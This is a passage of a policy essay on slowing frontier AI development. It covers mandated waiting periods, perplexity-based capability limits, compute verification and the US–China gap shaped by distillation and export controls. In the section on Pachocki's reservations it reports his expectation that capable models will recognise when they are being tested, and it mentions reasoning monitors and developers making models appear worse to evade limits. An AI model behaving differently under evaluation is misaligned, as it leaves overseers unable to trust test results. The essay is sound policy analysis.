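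A legally required waiting period would, in effect, set a minimum for what Ord calls generation time. Even if AI could build a successor instantly, a 75-day wait would allow fewer than five generations a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 26.

Waiting periods could make a large difference during an intelligence explosion. In the model by Chan and colleagues, software doubles in quality nine times in about 17 months, and the last doubling takes only two weeks. If each doubling required a new AI model, eight waits of 75 days would stretch the 17 months to about 37. Each doubling after the first would take at least 75 days, so research would never reach twice today's pace. Waits of 14 days would stretch the 17 months to only 21.

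These figures are upper limits, because developers could continue working with their older models. Suppose a new model makes research twice as fast as the old one. During a 75-day wait, the developer does half the work it could have done with the new model, so it loses the equivalent of 37 days. If the new model speeds up research by only 10%, the developer loses about a week, and a six-month cycle gets 4% longer instead of 41%. The rule therefore delays developers most when a new model is a big improvement on the last one, which is also when people most need time to study it.

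Companies can also work on several models at once. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, The Indian Express reports. Some may not have been enough of an advance to count under Amodei's rule. But if all had counted, Anthropic could have finished the second before it was allowed to use the first. Such a company could keep training new models and continue its research, but the models it used for research would always be at least 75 days old.

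Developers might also try to avoid triggering the wait by making many small improvements, none of which produced a "much more capable" model, or by using an unfinished version before training officially ended. The exemption for safety work is another weakness. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety and which as capabilities. The two often overlap. For example, a tool that finds errors in an AI system's reasoning could make the system both safer and more capable.

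The waiting period also ends on a set date, whether or not anyone understands the new model by then. Amodei would let an agency extend it, but Business Standard points out that there is no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help train its successor. Without such a method, an agency would have trouble justifying its decision either way.

### A limit on capability

A capability threshold delays developers only if they reach it before the required safety method is ready, and the delay lasts until it is. If they would reach the threshold in one year and the method takes three, the delay is two years. This is why Amodei's version appeals to people who want the pace of development to depend on safety research. According to Diario TI, he prefers thresholds to caps on compute and would let a qualified agency choose their values.

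The agency would need a way to measure capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as one such measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text. If it gives the tokens that actually follow the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, its log-perplexity is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

and its perplexity is $e$ raised to that number. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores mean better predictions.

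OpenAI measures this mainly on its own code, which its models haven't seen in training. The middle column below shows the scores as probabilities, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI reports or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 converses fluently |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 reasons usefully step by step |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model produces groundbreaking mathematics |
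| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative capabilities, of an unknown kind |

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go below a certain log-perplexity, in combination with other measurements, until they reach a concrete safety milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he named no first limit and no date, so nobody can yet calculate the delay.

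A perplexity limit has two advantages over a compute cap. Perplexity reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, and developers can measure it repeatedly during training. An inspector could therefore stop a run when it reached the limit, whereas many tests of dangerous abilities are informative only when a model is nearly finished.

### Pachocki's reservations

Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity has serious weaknesses. It doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and developers' scores are hard to compare because they use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict text equally well, but the first model's tokens average four characters and the second's average five. If the first has a log-perplexity of 0.8, the second will score about 1.0.

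This problem seems solvable. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, using the same tokens, and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested measuring bits per byte, which doesn't depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Companies would still need shared test data that none of them had trained on.

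A more serious problem is that perplexity doesn't capture much of the improvement made after pretraining. Reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. A law that restricted only perplexity would also give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

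Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, which depends on how much of any text is unpredictable. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 13% of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score is 0.30, but 38% if it is 0.60. Pachocki warns that, near the lowest possible score, small improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. A limit that looked cautious could then allow a large advance.

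The link between perplexity and particular abilities is also uncertain. Perplexity and mathematical ability may have improved together only because everything was improving, as thezvi says. Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be partly an artifact of the company's measurement method.

A legal limit would also give companies, which normally want the lowest perplexity they can get, a reason to make their models appear worse. A developer could leave text like the test data out of pretraining and teach the same skills later. Regulators would therefore have to choose the test data themselves, keep it secret and also test directly for dangerous abilities. Pachocki expects those ability tests to become less reliable, because more capable models will be better at recognising when they are being tested.

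### What inspectors can check

A compute freeze is the easiest of these limits to verify. Inspectors can count chips, compare a data centre's electricity use with its reported work, and check whether thousands of chips are connected for a single large run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for countries to check large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. A country that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several of these at once. However, many of the devices have not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

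Inspectors need to watch more hardware as algorithms improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 two years later. At that rate, it would take about 40 after five years, which would fit in an ordinary office building. But Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress had been much slower at small scales, so a hidden group with 40 chips might not benefit much from methods that large companies developed for enormous training runs.

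Checking compliance with a waiting period is harder. An inspector would have to know what a model was being used for, and the same request to fix some code could serve either a safety project or the next frontier model. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has begun to require computing clusters with tightly restricted access for its most sensitive models. If a law required every new model to stay on such a cluster during the waiting period, embedded evaluators could inspect a log of everything people asked it to do. They still couldn't tell whether a researcher had learned something from a permitted safety experiment and used it in the next model.

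To verify a capability threshold, inspectors need access to the model and a guarantee that the developer has shown them its most capable one. Chip records could help by revealing a large training run that the developer hadn't reported. MIRI's proposed research ban would be even harder to verify, because devices attached to chips can't detect new ideas.

### Starting earlier to go more slowly

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that starting the acceleration earlier could provide more time by making it more gradual. If governments banned automated AI research for two years while compute kept growing fivefold a year, 25 times as many AI researchers could start work when the ban ended. With an earlier start, there would be far fewer of them, so each step would take longer.

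Suppose that an acceleration starting in 2027 would last three years, and that one starting in 2029 would last only 18 months because developers would have more chips by then. The earlier acceleration would end six months sooner, but people would have twice as long to respond to it. Governments could pass laws and researchers could study automated AI research while it was still fairly weak.

The early start would also take away two years that researchers could have spent on safety beforehand, and nobody could undo it if the acceleration turned out faster than expected. It would spread the change out only if compute limited the pace. If AI systems quickly found ways to do the same research with far fewer chips, starting in 2027 would just bring the danger forward. A waiting period would make the early start less risky, because AI could begin contributing to research while the law kept each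 new model from immediately speeding up that research.

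## Whether one country can slow down without losing its lead

The usual objection to an American slowdown is that China would continue at the same speed and take the lead. David Sacks said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Amodei partly accepts this objection, writing in September that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

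Both men assume that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk questioned that assumption and concluded that the United States could probably slow down on its own and stay ahead, because Chinese developers make much of their progress by following American ones.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four months to 14. The gap varies partly because developers release models at irregular times. On Epoch's index, a Chinese Qwen model scored 145.3 in July 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking, also Chinese, scored 145.1 in November. Over the same months, American scores rose from 147.4 for Grok 4 to 154.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. The difference in scores between these models grew from about two points to nine in four months, although each score has a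 margin of error of about three points.

The seven-month estimate of China's lag may be too low. ChinaTalk adds two months because American companies keep their best models private for longer. China also trails by eight to ten months on secret tests, compared with four to six on public ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*.

These figures measure how long ago American models were as good as China's are now. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that this is different from how long China will take to reach today's American level. The time China will take matters more for a slowdown, and it could be much longer than seven months if Chinese developers had to get there without American help.

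### What chips alone would predict

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated how far behind China would be without that help. ChinaTalk reports that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute, this should put them about 13 months ahead.

The growth rates used earlier for a compute freeze give a similar answer. Suppose compute grows by a factor $C$ each year, algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor $E$, and both countries have the same algorithms. A sixteenfold advantage in compute is then worth

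$$\frac{12\,\ln 16}{\ln C+\ln E}$$

months. With fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in algorithms, this is about 12 months. It is 14 months if algorithms improve twofold and ten if they improve sixfold. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a higher estimate, of one to two years for a tenfold advantage. The formula gives ten months for that.

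The advantage could shrink if China put its chips into a single project. An older AI Futures Project estimate gave Google about 15% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%, but China as a whole also had 15%. Pooling would help less now, because each of America's technology giants has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

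### How much copying adds

The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The comparison fits because a fourfold increase would also close half the gap, by removing two of the four doublings that separate them from American companies.

Chinese companies distil on a large scale. In Senate testimony, Helen Toner (2026) described Anthropic's report that three of them had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five companies in five months.

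It is harder to say how much this helps. DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% by training it on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model. But a nearly state-of-the-art model has much less to learn from one that is only slightly better.

The estimate of 6.5 months looks right when the measured gap of about seven months is subtracted from the predicted 13. But if the true gap is nine months, as ChinaTalk's adjustment implies, only four months are left for all kinds of copying combined. The difference might also have causes other than copying. Kyle Chan, a Brookings expert, told a House committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have made genuine innovations. ChinaTalk replies that those innovations also reach American companies, which can run more experiments and probably make more discoveries.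 In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Bahrad Sokhansanj (2026) urged policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they lock in new restrictions.

ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader, because Chinese developers gain in other ways too. For example, they can buy training data and practice tasks for reinforcement learning months after American developers did, at a much lower price. Knowing that something is possible also helps. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

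### Why the follower slows down too

A developer that learns mainly by copying will struggle to surpass the model it copies. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models for this reason. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he said copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it difficult to surpass the leader. Another report said he wanted to avoid angering the White House.

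As a simple model, suppose China's own research would stay 13 months behind if America kept its present pace, and copying closes half the gap between that research and the best American model. China is then 6.5 months behind. If American developers slow down, Chinese research gets closer to the best American model, but Chinese developers also have less to copy.

| Progress the United States gives up | If China's pace doesn't depend on American models | If copying always closes half the distance |
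|---|---|---|
| None | US ahead by 6.5 months | US ahead by 6.5 months |
| 3 months | US ahead by 3.5 months | US ahead by 5 months |
| 6 months | US ahead by half a month | US ahead by 3.5 months |
| 9 months | China ahead by 2.5 months | US ahead by 2 months |
| 13 months | China ahead by 6.5 months | Level |

If American developers worked at half speed for a year, they would lose six months of progress and still be 3.5 months ahead. Amodei's waiting period would set them back less. In the earlier example where each new model doubles the speed of research, a 75-day wait sets a developer back about 37 days. With two new models a year, the developer would lose about two and a half months of progress, but only a little over one month of its lead.

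In the model, if American developers stopped completely, Chinese research would reach today's American level after 13 months and keep advancing. An American halt might therefore delay an intelligence explosion by only about a year, unless China also slowed down or had trouble getting chips.

Nobody knows whether copying would keep closing half the distance. Chinese developers might respond to an American slowdown by spending more on original research, which would shrink the lead faster than in the last column.

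The model also assumes that neither country has automated its AI research. If Chinese developers did and worked ten times as fast, while the Americans kept to today's pace, a 6.5-month lead would last about three weeks. This makes a limit on automated research in the US alone riskier than it appears from the table. According to ChinaTalk, China seems to copy most heavily in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself, and AI needs that skill to help build its successor.

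### Slower research or later releases

American developers could give up a lot of compute without losing their lead. A sixteenfold compute advantage is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for a little over three months of their 13-month lead over China's own research. If they gave up half their chips, that lead would fall to just under ten months. With copying, it would fall from 6.5 months to about five.

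A freeze is riskier because the lead keeps shrinking for as long as the freeze lasts. If American compute stayed fixed and Chinese compute doubled every year, the sixteenfold American advantage would be gone in four years. If Chinese compute grew fivefold a year, it would be gone in 21 months. ChinaTalk expects restrictions on compute or automated research to erase a significant part of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

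Delaying releases affects the gap differently. Suppose American companies keep each new model private for six months but continue their research at full speed. The best public American model is then only seven months ahead of China's own research. If copying closes half of that gap, China is 3.5 months behind the public models but 9.5 months behind the private ones. The American lead has grown by three months, although anyone comparing only public models would think it had almost halved.

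Delaying a release gives companies time to test a model before the public gets it, and ChinaTalk thinks it would preserve or even widen the true gap. But, like other limits on releases, it would do little to delay an intelligence explosion. Companies would lose some sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of those sales would go to Chinese companies.

### Export controls as an experiment

American export controls, which aim to limit China's supply of advanced chips, offer some evidence of what happens when a country has less compute. Since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and since December 2024 the United States has also banned sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in weaker rivals, calls the controls "incredibly successful". But Chinese models have stayed within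 months of American ones, even though 80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

This is a poor experiment, because China never lost access to American chips. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power to come from them by the end of 2027. Chinese companies get them in several ways:

- *Legal purchases.* In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the limits in the rules.
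- *Smuggling.* One network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips, some with false labels. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that American officials say DeepSeek trained its V4 model on smuggled chips. DeepSeek's technical report doesn't name the chips it used.
- *Renting.* This is the largest source. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented servers and fly home with it.

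The government was also slow, according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, which criticizes officials for taking months to restrict the H20, an Nvidia chip well suited to running reasoning models. The article adds that controls can hurt a whole industry more than they hurt any single training run. A Chinese company with few chips can still use most of them to train one good model, but it then has fewer for experiments and customers.

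China's own choices make the effect of US export controls harder to isolate. When the US approved sales of the more powerful H200 chip in January 2026, the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect domestic chipmakers. DeepSeek is now adapting its software to Huawei's chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's system for linking chips carries less than half as much data as Nvidia's, but Chinese hardware is catching up. Export controls could therefore delay China now but leave it less dependent on the US later.

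Strict enforcement seems to reduce China's supply of chips. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. In late 2026 the Commerce Department also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has postponed releases because it has fewer chips, and suggests that the gap, now three to six months, could grow to as much as nine.

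If it does, chips may not be the only reason, because American developers have also made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early estimate that distillers now collect 90–99% less data. But Anthropic expects them to find ways around its defences, and resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign servers. Hiding the reasoning does little to protect coding skills, since customers can see and test the code a model writes.

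### New restrictions on chips and copying

On 16 November 2026 the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*. To deter copying, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would impose export controls and sanctions on foreign companies that systematically extract American models' abilities, the Center for Data Innovation reports. If the bill doesn't become law before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

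The White House issued a memorandum in April calling foreign distillation campaigns a threat to national security. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that the memorandum needs stronger follow-up, including policy that addresses how access to chips makes distillation more useful. A company needs chips to train on the answers it collects from another company's model, so chip controls and limits on distillation should work better together than separately.

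### How large a lead would be enough

Stronger controls would give America more room to slow down, but American politicians may never feel they have enough. Zilan Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the US would need to be to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that the fear of losing is largely psychological, and that people support it with evidence that has little to do with the most capable models.

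Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, which weakens the argument some people make that China has an advantage in talent. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which others cite as an advantage. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and that electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks.

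Her argument is convincing for a slowdown of a few months. It is weaker for a slowdown of several years, because China might make better chips by then. China may also care less about having the best model. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of accepting a lag of one to two years and trying to win by using AI more widely, in robots, drones and weapons. On that view, how quickly each country puts AI to use matters more than slower American research, and safety rules are too small a burden to decide the race.

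Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations is more doubtful that a slowdown will happen. He sees a "collective fatalism" among AI developers, who believe that if someone can invent a technology, someone eventually will. He thinks this rules out an indefinite pause, and that investors' reactions give companies a strong reason not to slow down even if they want to. ChinaTalk's estimates address the fear of China but not this pressure from investors.

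### How a slowdown looks from China

Many Chinese commentators see the American debate as a plan to hold China back. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), republished from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a cover for investors' interests. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, warned against "fear-mongering" and confrontation.

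State media have their own reasons to present American policy this way, and Ma was wrong that no company would slow down, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. But the suspicion has some basis. In the essay where he called for a slower pace, Amodei also asked for tighter chip controls and wanted to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) similarly describes American policy on distillation as an attempt to keep access to AI in line with American interests.

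Chip controls and limits on copying help the United States slow down alone, but they also give China a reason to reject a joint slowdown. That is a problem for anyone who wants a long delay, because on the figures above, the United States can delay by only about a year if it acts alone.

China might still restrict its most capable models for its own reasons. Claude Mythos's hacking abilities alarmed the White House so much that the government in effect began to require approval for frontier models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether Beijing will react the same way when a Chinese developer builds an equally capable model. Zhipu's co-founder, Tang Jie, predicted in June that there would be such a Chinese model before the end of 2026.

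The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The next exchange was due by November, and The Straits Times reported that Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at a summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November.

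A channel for reporting incidents could keep an accident from turning into a military crisis, but it doesn't slow anyone's research. The United States and China have struggled to settle even their narrower dispute over the copying of AI models. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials complained that Chinese developers were collecting the output of American models. The Chinese side defended distillation (training one model on another's output) as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Later that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.
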